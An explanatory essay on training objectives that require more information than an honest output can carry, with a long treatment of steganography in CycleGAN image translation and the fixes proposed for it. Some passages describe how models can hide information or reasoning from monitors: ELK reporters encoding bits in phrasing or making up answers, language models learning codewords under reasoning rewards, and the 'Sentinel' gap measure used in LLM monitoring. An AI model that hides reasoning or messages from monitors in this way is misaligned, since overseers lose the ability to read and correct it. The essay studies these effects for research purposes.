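# Objectives that require more information than an honest output can carry

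## Information, capacity and demand

Engineers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it in many small steps to lower a number called the loss. The rule that computes the loss is the training objective. Many objectives compare an output directly with a correct answer, while others score the output by what a second model can recover from it. For instance, an image translator turns aerial photographs into street maps, and its loss depends on how closely another network can rebuild each photograph from the map alone. A language model may summarize a long task and receive a reward when a later model finishes the task from that summary. In both cases, the model that produces the output is the encoder, and the model that uses it is the decoder.

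The output usually also has an intended reader, the person or system it should inform, who reads it by its ordinary meaning. Someone looking for an address reads a street map this way. Photographs show the colour of roofs, but street maps do not. If the loss falls when the decoder recovers a photograph's roof colours from the map, training rewards the encoder for putting those colours into the map in a form that the decoder can read and the map reader overlooks. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking carrier is called steganography, and *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reported a case of it in a widely used image translator. The same pressure can arise when developers score a model's stated reasons, summaries or records by how much another system can extract from them.

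Information theory provides units for comparing how much information an objective requires with how much an honest output can carry.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The theory goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). According to its abstract, a sender can transmit less by exploiting the statistical structure of the message and "the nature of the final destination of the information". Both matter here because the decoder and the intended reader are different destinations for the same output.

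One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so a roof that may have any of four equally likely colours holds 2 bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, entropy gives the average uncertainty about a source X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If 70 per cent of roofs are red and the other three colours have 10 per cent each, the entropy of a roof drops to about 1.36 bits. A decoder that has learned these frequencies can guess red every time and be right on 14 roofs out of 20 without using the map. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that the output carried the information, because some of the accuracy may come from what the decoder already knew about sources of that kind.

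Mutual information is the amount by which seeing an output Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If the map does not reduce the decoder's uncertainty about the roofs, the mutual information is zero.

The data-processing inequality says that no processing of an output can add information about the source. If X influences Z only by way of Y, then

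I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in the textbook *Information Theory*, prove the inequality by splitting the information that Y and Z jointly contain about X in two ways. Counting Y first gives I(X;Y), because Z adds nothing once Y is known. Counting Z first gives I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). In training, a larger or more capable decoder may therefore use the map better, but it cannot extract more information about a particular photograph than the map carries.

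### How many bits a given accuracy costs

Most objectives tolerate some error. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the least information about the source that a reconstruction X̂ must carry if its average error is to stay at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average error at most D

The standard example is a number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with squared error as the measure. For D below the variance,

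R(D) = ½ log₂(variance/D)

and for any larger D the answer is zero, because guessing the mean already suffices. With a variance of 1, an average squared error of 1/4 costs one bit and an error of 1/16 costs two. Each further bit divides the permitted error by four. The error never reaches zero, so exact recovery of a continuous quantity would take infinitely many bits. The Gaussian is also the worst case: Polyanskiy and Wu show that any other source with the same variance needs at most this many bits for the same squared error.

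Training objectives seldom specify a target loss. The optimiser keeps lowering the loss for as long as it can, and for a continuous source, such as a model's internal state, the information required keeps growing as the loss falls. An objective that requires a modest amount of information at the loss a model reaches early in training may require far more than the output can carry at the loss it approaches near the end.

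For one common type of loss the link to information is more direct still. Under log loss, the decoder assigns a probability to each possible source, and the loss is log₂ of one over the probability it gave to the true one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *ALICE*, studied objectives that translate an item into another form and back and score the result against the original. They proved that the average loss L on such a round trip equals the conditional entropy H(X|Y) plus a term for the mismatch between the decoder's probabilities and the best possible ones. The mismatch is never negative, so H(X|Y) ≤ L, and for a source with a finite number of possible values

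I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − L

If a source contains 40 bits of information and a decoder predicts it from the output with a loss of 10 bits, the output must carry at least 30 bits about the source. Early in training, much of the improvement may come from the decoder learning to use information already in the output. Once the decoder uses all of that information, the loss can fall further only if the output carries more.

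### Honest capacity and the central inequality

Let M be the ordinary meaning of an output Y, which is everything the intended reader takes from it. Two maps that differ only slightly in one shade of grey have the same M. Four quantities describe the situation.

- Honest capacity, C, is the most information about the source, in bits, that an output can give its intended reader. It is the largest value of I(X;M) that the format and its conventions permit.
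- Demand is the least information about the source that the output must carry for the objective to reach a given loss. Where the loss is an average error D, demand is R(D).
- Excess demand is demand minus honest capacity, when that is above zero.
- Spare room is the set of differences that the format can physically hold but the intended reader ignores.

Call an output honest if everything it carries about the source lies in its ordinary meaning. A decoder may examine every pixel of such an output and will still find nothing about the source beyond M. This gives a chain:

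R(D) ≤ I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Y) = I(X;M) ≤ C

The first step follows from the definition of R(D), the second from the data-processing inequality, the equality from the definition of "honest", and the last step from the definition of C. So if demand exceeds honest capacity, no honest output reaches the target loss. The chain holds for every encoder and decoder, so more data, longer training or a bigger network doesn't change this.

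The reasoning adapts a classical result about noisy channels. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that a sender who needs R(D) bits for each source symbol, over a channel that carries at most C bits per use, can send no more than C/R(D) symbols per use. Here the reader's conventions set the limit instead of noise. They also prove that long, carefully designed codes can come arbitrarily close to the limit, but that result is harder to apply here because a writer of plain English cannot redesign English to suit the source. When demand is below honest capacity, an honest solution may therefore exist, but neither its existence nor training's success in finding it is guaranteed.

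The weak point of the definition is M. A map legend settles what a map means, but nobody can list everything a competent reader takes from a paragraph. A close formal relative avoids the problem by comparing readers. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, start from the observation that encryption may leave all of a text's information in place and still make it useless to anyone without the key. They therefore measure usable information: how much better a given class of decoders performs a task when it sees the text than when it does not. Their "steganographic gap" is the usable information for a Receiver, who knows the code, minus that for a Sentinel, a comparable model that does not:

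gap = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

The Sentinel roughly represents the intended reader, and a positive gap indicates a hidden channel, meaning information in the spare capacity that some decoder uses. The gap is measured in the task's units, such as percentage points of accuracy, so it does not measure how many bits an objective required. Whether information counts as hidden also depends on the Sentinel, since a stronger one may read what a weaker one missed, which shrinks the gap even though the text has not changed.

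### Twenty roofs

An aerial photograph shows twenty houses, and each roof has one of four equally likely colours, independently of the others. There are 4²⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, so the colours hold 20 × 2 = 40 bits. By convention, the map draws every roof in the same grey. Chu and colleagues point out that a single map of this kind fits a vast number of photographs, which may differ in rooftop colour or the position of trees.

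For roof colour, then, the honest capacity of the map is zero. A decoder that sees an honest map can only guess, and on average it gets 5 of the 20 right. How large the demand is depends on how many roofs the objective wants right. For a source with m equally likely values and a share D of wrong answers, Polyanskiy and Wu give

R(D) = log₂ m − h(D) − D log₂(m − 1)

where h(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D)) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. The formula holds up to the error rate of pure guessing, beyond which the demand is zero. The subtracted terms are the most uncertainty that can remain when a guess is wrong with probability D: whether it is wrong, and if so which of the other values is correct. With m = 4 and twenty roofs, the demand is as follows.

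| Roofs right, on average | Demand on the map (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 15.8 |
| 18 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 40 |

Because the honest capacity is zero, every figure in the right-hand column is also the excess demand. Demand rises steeply towards the end of the table. Going from 18 correct roofs to 20 takes 12.5 bits, about three times as many as going from 5 to 10.

Suppose each pixel of the map can stay as it is or shift one grey level up or down without a human reader seeing the difference. Each pixel then has three possible states and can hold log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Recording all 20 roof colours exactly takes 40 bits, which requires at least 26 pixels. A map of 256 by 256 pixels could hold about 104,000 bits, some 2,600 times what the roofs require. The decoder can therefore score 20 out of 20 from a map on which the reader sees only grey roofs.

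The excess depends on both the objective and the convention. If the mapmaker adds four roof tints and a legend explaining them, the honest capacity for roof colour rises to 40 bits and the excess disappears, even though the objective hasn't changed.

### What training may produce instead

The inequality implies that the model cannot reach the target loss with honest outputs. We cannot predict from it what the model will do instead. Several outcomes are possible, and more than one can occur at once.

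The simplest outcome is that the loss stays high. The decoder guesses the roof colours, gets a quarter of them right, and training levels off there. Under squared error, the best guess is the average of the four possible colours, which is a muddy brown or grey. Li and colleagues note that pixel-by-pixel losses like this one tend to give blurry images. The blur is disappointing, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what information the decoder has.

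The output may also change in ways the reader can see, such as a longer summary or speckles on a map. Added length can be a legitimate solution if the objective does not also penalize it, because a longer text can honestly carry more information. Garbled text or speckles encode information visibly, so the reader can tell that something is there but cannot interpret it.

An encoder with too little capacity minimizes its loss by keeping the information that lowers the loss most and dropping the rest, which may be exactly what the reader needed. A model can also make up content when its objective rewards the appearance of information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains a clear case, though it is an argument rather than an experiment. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a "reporter" to answer questions truthfully from the internal state of another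 model, the predictor. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a truthful reporter distinguishes between situations that look identical on camera. The Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick some world that fits the camera images, then describe that world. Its answers would be made up but could vary as much as the objective required.

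The remaining possibility is a hidden channel, in which the loss falls and the output looks normal, but its unused capacity carries the information that an honest output could not.

### When a hidden channel forms

A hidden channel needs spare capacity, a decoder that can learn the code, and no effective penalty on using it. If any of these is missing, excess demand must have some other effect.

Outputs usually have room for extra information. Images can carry it in their low-order grey levels, and text can carry it in synonyms, word order and punctuation. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals to reward a reporter when its answers help an auxiliary model, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then send large amounts of information through phrasing and syntax without changing what its answers mean. It could also answer arbitrarily wherever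 the human does not know the truth, and use those answers as a code. The Center judged such channels to be "essentially always available". Contest entrants tried to close them by stripping out phrasing and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. In the Center's harder counterexample, the reporter encodes information in its choice among worlds that a human would find equally plausible. This requires that a model could compute such a code efficiently, which is uncertain and which the Center calls a substantive additional assumption.

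A difference in the output lowers the loss only if a decoder can use it. This is easiest for a co-trained decoder, because it and the encoder can develop a private convention step by step as they learn together. A model that later reads its own text is in a similar position. A fresh decoder, which has never trained with the encoder, has no access to the convention, so it is useful in tests. A code that can be learned in principle may still not be learned in practice. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), language models readily learned to pass hidden messages but mostly failed to carry out hidden reasoning, except on a knapsack problem whose answers included many arbitrary choices that could hold the code.

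Many objectives already include a penalty that should keep the output normal, such as one based on a second network's score for how realistic a map looks. Such a penalty works only if it responds to the differences the code uses. If it misses shifts of one grey level, all 104,000 bits remain available to the code. Penalties on the amount of information have a different weakness, because they treat a bit the same whether it is in the meaning or in the code. In their *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed a design in which a predictor must work from a reporter's answers alone, which puts a lot of pressure on those answers. The discussion of the proposal includes the concession that simple measures such as an entropy penalty, which penalizes the amount of information in the answers, do not deal with steganography in general.

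### Codes without intent, and codes without excess demand

The encoder and decoder can learn to hide information in a map without any intent to deceive. At the start of training, the encoder's maps differ in many faint, accidental ways, and some of these differences happen to correlate with roof colour. The decoder's next update makes it rely slightly more on these differences because that lowers the loss, and the encoder's next update makes them slightly more regular for the same reason. After many thousands of steps, the two networks share a code, although neither contains any representation of a map reader from whom to hide it. Chu and colleagues write that their model learns to "cheat", with the quotation marks in the original. Calling the information "hidden" likewise means that a person reading the map doesn't notice it, and doesn't imply that the networks have a motive.

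Excess demand does not always produce a hidden code, as the other outcomes show. With enough random noise in the map's pixels, for example, the roofs stay unknown however strongly the objective rewards recovering them. A hidden code can also arise without excess demand. Anwar and colleagues trained language models to follow a series of coin flips and state how the coin ends up. The coin's state is one bit, which the word "heads" or "tails" carries in full, so an honest output had ample capacity. The researchers used a reward on the reasoning itself to teach one model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A baseline model trained only on the task could not extract 92 per cent of the usable information in that reasoning. A penalty on plain words can have the same effect as this reward for codewords, for instance when a monitor marks a model down for mentioning a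 forbidden topic that still helps it with the task.

A hidden code is therefore weak evidence that an objective required more information than an honest output could carry, unless someone has also estimated how much it could carry. The reverse inference is stronger. If a decoder recovers more about the source than the output's ordinary meaning can carry, and more than it could have guessed, the extra information must have come through some other channel.

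## CycleGAN: photographs hidden in generated maps

The map translator in the roof example is based on CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras, summer landscapes into winter ones, or aerial photographs into street maps. Many earlier translators learned from matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same streets. CycleGAN needs only a set of photographs and a set of maps, without being told which ones match.

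### Two generators and two discriminators

CycleGAN trains four neural networks at once. In Chu and colleagues' notation, the generator F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and the generator G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. (Zhu and colleagues swap F and G.) One discriminator learns to tell real maps from generated ones, and another does the same for photographs. A generator's loss falls when the corresponding discriminator classifies its output as real.

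The discriminators check only whether an image looks like a real one of its kind, so F could pass its discriminator with a convincing map of the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many mappings from photographs to maps produce the right overall mix of maps. They also found that training on the adversarial loss alone often collapsed, with every input giving the same output.

To tie each output to its input, they borrowed an idea from language translation: a sentence translated from English into French and back should return to the original. The cycle loss applies this to images:

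cycle loss = ‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖

GFx is the photograph that G rebuilds from the map Fx, and FGy is the map that F rebuilds from the photograph Gy. The bars stand for the total absolute difference between pixels, and training averages both terms over many images. For the full objective, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the cycle loss by 10 and added it to the two discriminator-based losses.

At each training step, the system sends a photograph and a map on their round trips and adjusts both generators to lower the total loss. The correction for a badly rebuilt photograph passes back through G into F, so F changes in whatever way helps G rebuild photographs. G therefore acts as a decoder trained alongside F. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as a pair of autoencoders, networks that convert an input into an intermediate form and then reconstruct it. In CycleGAN, the intermediate form must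 also look like an image of the other kind.

### Unequal demands on the two round trips

When a map is translated into a photograph and back, the streets, parks and water visible in the photograph can give F nearly everything it needs to redraw the map.

Translating a photograph into a map and back creates the same problem as the roof example, but for everything that maps leave out. A vast number of photographs fit the same map, but the loss requires G to reproduce the original one pixel by pixel. From an honest map, G could put streets and buildings in the right places but would have to guess the rest. *Disentangled Unsupervised Image Translation via Restricted Information Flow* (Usman, Bashkirova and Saenko, 2021) states more generally that a translated image can naturally show only attributes that both kinds of image share. If the source has others, such as a moustache on a face that the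 system must turn into a woman's, the generator can pass them on only by hiding them.

F cannot draw the missing details visibly on the map, because the discriminator would learn to recognize such maps as fake. A faint signal is more likely to go undetected. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest that this is partly because the discriminator never receives a real and a generated image of the same content, so it cannot compare the altered image with a clean version.

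Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that the rebuilt images were often close to the originals, even for aerial photographs and maps, where the photographs contain far more varied information. They reported this as an observation about reconstruction quality and did not investigate how the extra detail survived.

### Dots on a grey roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and then gave it a photograph that had not been in the training set. CycleGAN converted the photograph into a map, then used the map to rebuild a nearly identical photograph. A white roof in the original had a pattern of black dots. The same area was solid grey on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction exactly as before. The researchers saw the same effect with almost every photograph they tried, and also when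 they trained CycleGAN on other datasets.

G's only input was the map. It could not have memorized the dots, because the photograph was new, and knowledge of typical roofs would not supply that particular pattern. By the data-processing inequality, the information must have been in the map.

To look for the hidden information, the researchers applied adaptive histogram equalization, which increases the contrast around each pixel, to a generated map and a real training map. The generated map contained a fine-grained pattern that the real map lacked, including in areas that look empty to the naked eye. This pattern might have been a harmless by-product of the generator, so the next experiment tested whether G depends on it.

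### Noise and compression

Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed:

V = E‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖

E denotes an average, which they approximated with 50 photographs. They varied the noise's amplitude, ε, which sets how much a typical pixel's value changes, and its spatial correlation, σ, which sets how smoothly the noise varies from one pixel to the next.

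V was near its maximum once the amplitude reached 3/256, or three steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A person would not notice a change this small, and it would barely affect a decoder that used only the visible streets and blocks. G must therefore rely on very small differences in pixel values.

Smoother noise had the opposite effect, with V falling quickly to its minimum once σ reached 2. Smooth noise raises or lowers neighbouring pixel values together, so the differences between them barely change. This suggests that most of the information about the photograph lies in rapid variation between nearby pixels. The broad areas of colour remain free for the visible map, so the map and the hidden information can share an image with little interference.

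Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG shrinks files partly by discarding fine variation that viewers hardly notice, and the noise test had located the signal in that variation.

V compares two reconstructions with each other, not with the original photograph, so a decoder could score highly simply because it is fragile. Bashkirova and colleagues found that another translator, UNIT, was highly sensitive to noise even when the intermediate image was the richer of the two and could easily hold an honest translation. The noise test is therefore best read together with the roof dots, which show that the map carries information about the photograph.

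Bashkirova and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They replaced the colour of every pixel in a generated map with the nearest colour from the palette of real maps, then asked the model to rebuild the photograph. The replacement removes small deviations but preserves the map's meaning, since roads stay roads and parks stay parks. It raised CycleGAN's average reconstruction error, measured in pixel differences, by 21.8 on aerial photographs and maps, and by 27.4 on video-game street scenes and their segmentation maps, which colour each pixel by type of object.

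### Two trees

Chu and colleagues next examined how the signal represents a single object. They took a photograph x with a grass field and made two edited copies, x′ and x″, each with a tree added in a different place. Subtracting the original map from the new ones gave the change that each tree caused:

Δ′ = Fx′ − Fx and Δ″ = Fx″ − Fx

They then added both changes to the original map. F had never produced this combined map, but G used it to rebuild a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts.

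A first-order approximation accounts for the result. If the changes are small enough, G responds to them almost linearly:

G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + dG·Δ′ + dG·Δ″

Here dG describes how small changes to the map Fx affect the photograph. Each tree contributes its own term, and the terms add up. As a further check, the researchers scaled a change up and down and found that the rebuilt photograph varied roughly in proportion.

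Two other observations show that the code is not simply a picture within a picture. The change caused by one tree extended far beyond the area around it. When the researchers added Δ′ to a different map, G did not necessarily produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. Because the same pattern of pixels can produce a tree on one map and nothing recognizable on another, collecting such patterns one at a time would not yield a dictionary of the code.

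### Maps as adversarial examples

Researchers already knew of a related weakness in image classifiers. A carefully chosen change to an image, too small for a person to see, can make a classifier mislabel it. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

Chu and colleagues constructed adversarial examples for G. They chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated starting map y₀, kept G fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until G produced the target:

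y* = arg min ‖Gy − x*‖, taken over maps y

Adding a faint signal to virtually any map was enough to change the photograph that G rebuilt from it, and the altered map looked the same as the original. What a person sees on the map therefore constrains the rebuilt photograph very little.

Chu and colleagues concluded that training CycleGAN amounts to an adversarial attack. Gradient descent can find these special maps one at a time, and training pushes F to generate them in a single pass. A classifier's training does nothing to help an attacker, but F and G are both adjusted to lower the same cycle loss, so G learns to respond to the perturbations that F learns to add to the map. As evidence, the researchers found that the change needed to turn y₀ into y* shrank as training went on. They describe this as a degree of "cooperation" in G.

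### Testing the explanation

The experiments establish that a hidden channel exists and that G uses it. Chu and colleagues attribute the channel to a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Photographs contain more information than maps ordinarily convey, so a perfect one-to-one correspondence is impossible and the extra information goes into the hidden signal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the mismatch.

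The claim of impossibility needs a qualification, because unequal variety rules out a perfect match between photographs and maps that a map reader could follow, but may not rule out every perfect match. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that CycleGAN's loss can reach zero only if the generators match the two sets of images one to one and preserve their probabilities. With finitely many possible images on each side, such a match requires equal entropy, but with continuous pixel values it does not. For example, a probability-preserving match exists even between the points of a line segment and those of a square. A perfect match between photographs and maps may exist in the same sense, but it would pack the extra detail into minute differences of shade.

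Moriakov and colleagues also proved that when a perfect solution exists, there are usually many. Any rearrangement of the photographs that preserves their probabilities yields another solution with zero loss, so the loss does not distinguish the meaningful solution from the others. A low cycle loss is therefore poor evidence of a correct translation, even when the two sets of images contain the same amount of information.

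Comparing the two directions of translation supports the mismatch explanation. Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to the intermediate image on both round trips between game scenes and segmentation maps. When CycleGAN went from scene to segmentation map and back, the error rose rapidly and levelled off at a noise amplitude of 0.08, as expected if the noise destroyed a fragile code. In the other direction, the error grew in proportion to the noise. Both trips used the same dataset and training method, and the fragile code appeared where the intermediate image carried less information.

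Other results show that a model can hide information even without a large mismatch. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to translate between synthetic images of two actors performing the same actions, with identical backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Each pose of one actor has a counterpart for the other, so an honest translation could show the pose openly. The researchers were surprised that the model still showed signs of a hidden signal. The only evidence is its sensitivity to noise, which they scored at 6.5, compared with 251 for aerial photographs and maps. The datasets differ too much for these scores to measure how much information each model hid, but the result suggests that a faint code may be easier to learn than the correct mapping, even when both would work.

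Face editing is a less clear-cut case. Sanchez and Valstar (2020), in *A recurrent cycle consistency loss for progressive face-to-face synthesis*, studied StarGAN, which changes attributes such as hair colour and also trains with a cycle loss. When they asked a trained model to give a face black hair, then fed the result back and asked for blonde hair, the model returned the original photograph. This happened whatever the second request was, so the first output must have carried an invisible copy of much of its source.

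Their measurements fit this account. They scored how closely the statistics of two sets of images match, with lower scores meaning a closer match. Blonde-haired faces made directly from the originals scored 28.6 against the real photographs. The supposedly blonde faces from the second pass scored 21.0, because they were largely the originals again. Both sides of this translation are faces, so there is no gap like the one between photographs and maps, but the objective still requires some information that an honest output can't carry. StarGAN receives the original hair colour as a label when it reverses an edit, but a label such as "brown" does not specify the exact shades and highlights that the first edit painted over.

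Nobody knows how large the excess was in the map experiments. Chu and colleagues give no figure in bits. Calculating a lower bound would require the rate-distortion function of aerial photographs at the error that CycleGAN reached, and an estimate of how much the visible map contributed. Measuring the signal directly is no easier because it cannot be separated from the image that contains it, as Bashkirova and colleagues note. Usman and colleagues derive a limit in bits, but it applies to a separate set of numbers that accompanies the image in their system.

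The evidence also lacks a control run without the demand to reconstruct the photograph. The closest experiment is by Zhu and colleagues, who removed parts of the loss while training on street photographs and label maps. With no cycle loss, or with only its forward half, the model produced identical label maps whatever the photograph. They assessed the quality of the translations and did not look for hidden signals. A control is hard to design because removing the cycle loss may remove the visible information along with the hidden information. A better experiment would keep the loss but reduce the variety of the photographs, for example by giving every roof the same colour, and then check whether the hidden signal weakened.

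### A 2026 retelling

The finding is still cited as an example of trained systems exploiting their objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning. The paper presents it as collusion between learned models, next to a case in which an agent whose reward rose when its partner succeeded appeared to make the partner's tasks easier. The comparison is reasonable to the extent that F and G lower a shared loss, provided that "collusion" does not imply a plan.

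Parts of Dharna and colleagues' account go further than the 2017 experiments. They write that the generator hides a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph in the map, but Chu and colleagues claimed only that it hides "at least some of the information". Dharna and colleagues also say that the roof's dot pattern is in the pixel noise of the grey patch itself. No experiment traced the dots to that patch, and the two-tree test gives a reason to doubt that they were there, because the signal for one tree spread far across the map.

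When Zhu and colleagues had CycleGAN label street photographs, it classified 58 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a system trained on matched pairs. It had learned a good deal about what the images showed, so Dharna and colleagues' further claim that the model hides the photograph instead of learning what the parts of the image represent is too strong as a general description of CycleGAN. However, its reconstructions did not depend on labelling the images correctly. In one of the game scenes that Bashkirova and colleagues tested, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, and then rebuilt the car perfectly.

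## How later image-translation models removed the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting two ways to repair CycleGAN. One was to give the map an extra channel for information that a street map cannot show. The other was to stop the generators from hiding information, which might push them towards matching the visible content. Researchers tried both between 2018 and 2024, and some also reduced how much reconstruction the objective rewards. More recently, researchers have used the same kind of round trip to train models that describe images in words.

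### Noise between the generators

Random noise destroys the hidden signal in a trained CycleGAN, so Bashkirova and colleagues added noise during training. Their cycle loss for photographs is

‖G(Fx + z) − x‖

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. If the noise drowns out a faint pattern, G cannot use it and F gains nothing by producing it. The researchers chose the weakest noise at which the rebuilt images lost details that the translation should lose, such as road texture. For maps, this was about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

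They then repeated the palette test. On game scenes, the reconstruction error added by replacing the colours fell from 27.4 to 9.2, and the noise-sensitivity score fell from 447 to 94. On aerial photographs and maps, the added error fell from 21.8 to 12.3, but the sensitivity score fell only from 251 to 222. Translation improved slightly, with average accuracy per class rising from 22.6 to 24.0 per cent on game scenes and from 23.3 to 24.2 per cent on maps.

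The larger change on game scenes may not be due to noise alone, because the researchers also cut the weights on the two cycle losses there, from 10 each to 5 and 3. They report that lower weights without noise gave unreliable translations. On maps the weights stayed at 10, so that comparison isolates the effect of noise, and more than half of the original palette effect remained after noise was added.

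Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise suggests why. A signal of typical size s, under independent noise of typical size σ, carries at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

bits per pixel. With a signal of one brightness level and noise of eight, the limit is about 0.011 bits per pixel, or 730 bits for a map of 256 by 256 pixels. The same map could hold about 104,000 bits without noise, so the noise removes more than 99 per cent of the spare capacity. Yet 730 bits is still 18 times what the twenty roof colours in the earlier example require, and a signal of two levels raises the limit to about 2,900.

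To use this remaining capacity, an encoder has to spread each bit over many pixels. Independent noise of eight levels averages out to half a level over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a decoder can usually detect a one-level shift of the whole block. Because the loss still rewards recovering the photograph, training favours patterns that are smoother, larger or stronger than the original code. The results on maps are consistent with a sturdier code of this kind, but a weakened version of the old code could produce similar scores.

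An encoder can also overcome noise of a fixed strength by amplifying its signal. *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) describes a system that labels each pixel of a street photograph with a type of object, then rebuilds the photograph from the label scores. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt scaled the Gaussian noise to the strength of each image's scores, so amplifying the scores would also amplify the noise. This prevents the encoder from overcoming the noise by amplification, though they did it to compare Gaussian noise fairly with the noise that comes from rounding the scores to a few fixed levels.

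With noise injection, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 5.7 percentage points higher than in the same system without noise, and 4.9 points higher than in a plain labelling network. Adding the reconstruction task without noise had therefore reduced the overlap by 0.8 points. Unlike CycleGAN, this system learned from photographs with correct labels, so the gain may not carry over to training on unpaired images.

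### Denoisers and filters

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoising network between the generators to remove faint, fine-grained patterns. They translated daytime images into night-time ones to train labelling networks, and reported better results than with CycleGAN and two other translators. The denoiser is differentiable, so corrections from the cycle loss can pass back through it to the first generator. This keeps training possible, but it also lets the generator learn to produce patterns that the denoiser leaves intact.

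In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues tested this approach on cell nuclei. They used a CycleGAN to turn masks, which mark the position and shape of each nucleus, into synthetic microscope images and back, so that they could train a network to find nuclei on the matching pairs of images and masks. In one case, the standard CycleGAN generated an image with only one visible nucleus, and its second generator still recovered the original mask almost perfectly.

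A microscope image can show every nucleus in a mask, so an honest output could carry the information this round trip required. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator hardly responds to missing nuclei because an image with fewer nuclei still looks realistic.

They compared the denoiser, which they kept frozen during training, with Gaussian noise and with their own filter. The filter uses the discrete cosine transform to express an image as a sum of wave patterns, then deletes the finest half of them. It acts only on the copy sent to the second generator, so the discriminator still receives the full image. The researchers trained a nucleus-finding network on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real images. The table gives the network's F1 score, which penalizes both missed nuclei and false detections and is 100 for a perfect result. The two collections are the varied Data Science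 Bowl (DSB) images and the more uniform BBBC039.

| Change to the cycle path | DSB, 50% overlap required | DSB, 75% overlap required | BBBC039, 75% overlap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 61.1 ± 52 |
| Frozen denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 82.6 ± 10 |
| Cosine filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |

With the denoiser, the rebuilt masks still contained some nuclei that the images did not show, so part of the hidden signal had survived. Noise removed these nuclei, but the texture of the visible ones became less realistic, and the results varied greatly across three training runs. Utz and colleagues think the noise made training less stable.

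The team saw no phantom nuclei with the cosine filter. The filter deletes fine texture inside each nucleus, which a mask doesn't need, but it would do more damage in tasks where fine detail matters. Even with the filter, the generated images differed from the original masks, so the team paired each image with its rebuilt mask instead. Blocking the hidden channel had made the image and the rebuilt mask agree, but it had not made the first generator draw everything in its input.

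### A separate place for the missing detail

Chu and colleagues proposed keeping the map's three colour channels and adding a fourth for the decoder. This declared side channel would hold information that the main output cannot. At 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels, it could hold about 524,000 bits, and the visible map could stay free of the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues do not explain what should fill the fourth channel when someone starts with an ordinary street map and wants a photograph.

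Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented CycleGAN*, solved this by giving the extra information a known distribution. For a photograph x, their system first generates a map ỹ. An encoder E then compares the two and writes what the map lacks into a separate code, which G uses with the map to rebuild the photograph:

code = E(x, ỹ)

rebuilt photograph = G(ỹ, code)

Another discriminator pushes these codes to look like random draws from a Gaussian distribution. A user who has only a map can then draw one or more random codes and get a plausible photograph from each. Almahairi and colleagues explain that random numbers would not be enough without the encoder, because the cycle loss would require G to return the same photograph whatever numbers it received. G would therefore learn to ignore them.

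The side channel removes the need for a hidden one only if it is large enough, and this objective does not directly penalize an encoder that uses both. Bashkirova and colleagues tested a related translator, MUNIT, which records features specific to one kind of image in an eight-number style code. With a cycle loss added, MUNIT scored 21.4 on the palette test for aerial photographs, almost the same as CycleGAN's 21.8. Eight numbers are probably too few to record the trees and rooftops in a photograph. On game scenes MUNIT scored only 2.5, but its labels there were also much less accurate than CycleGAN's.

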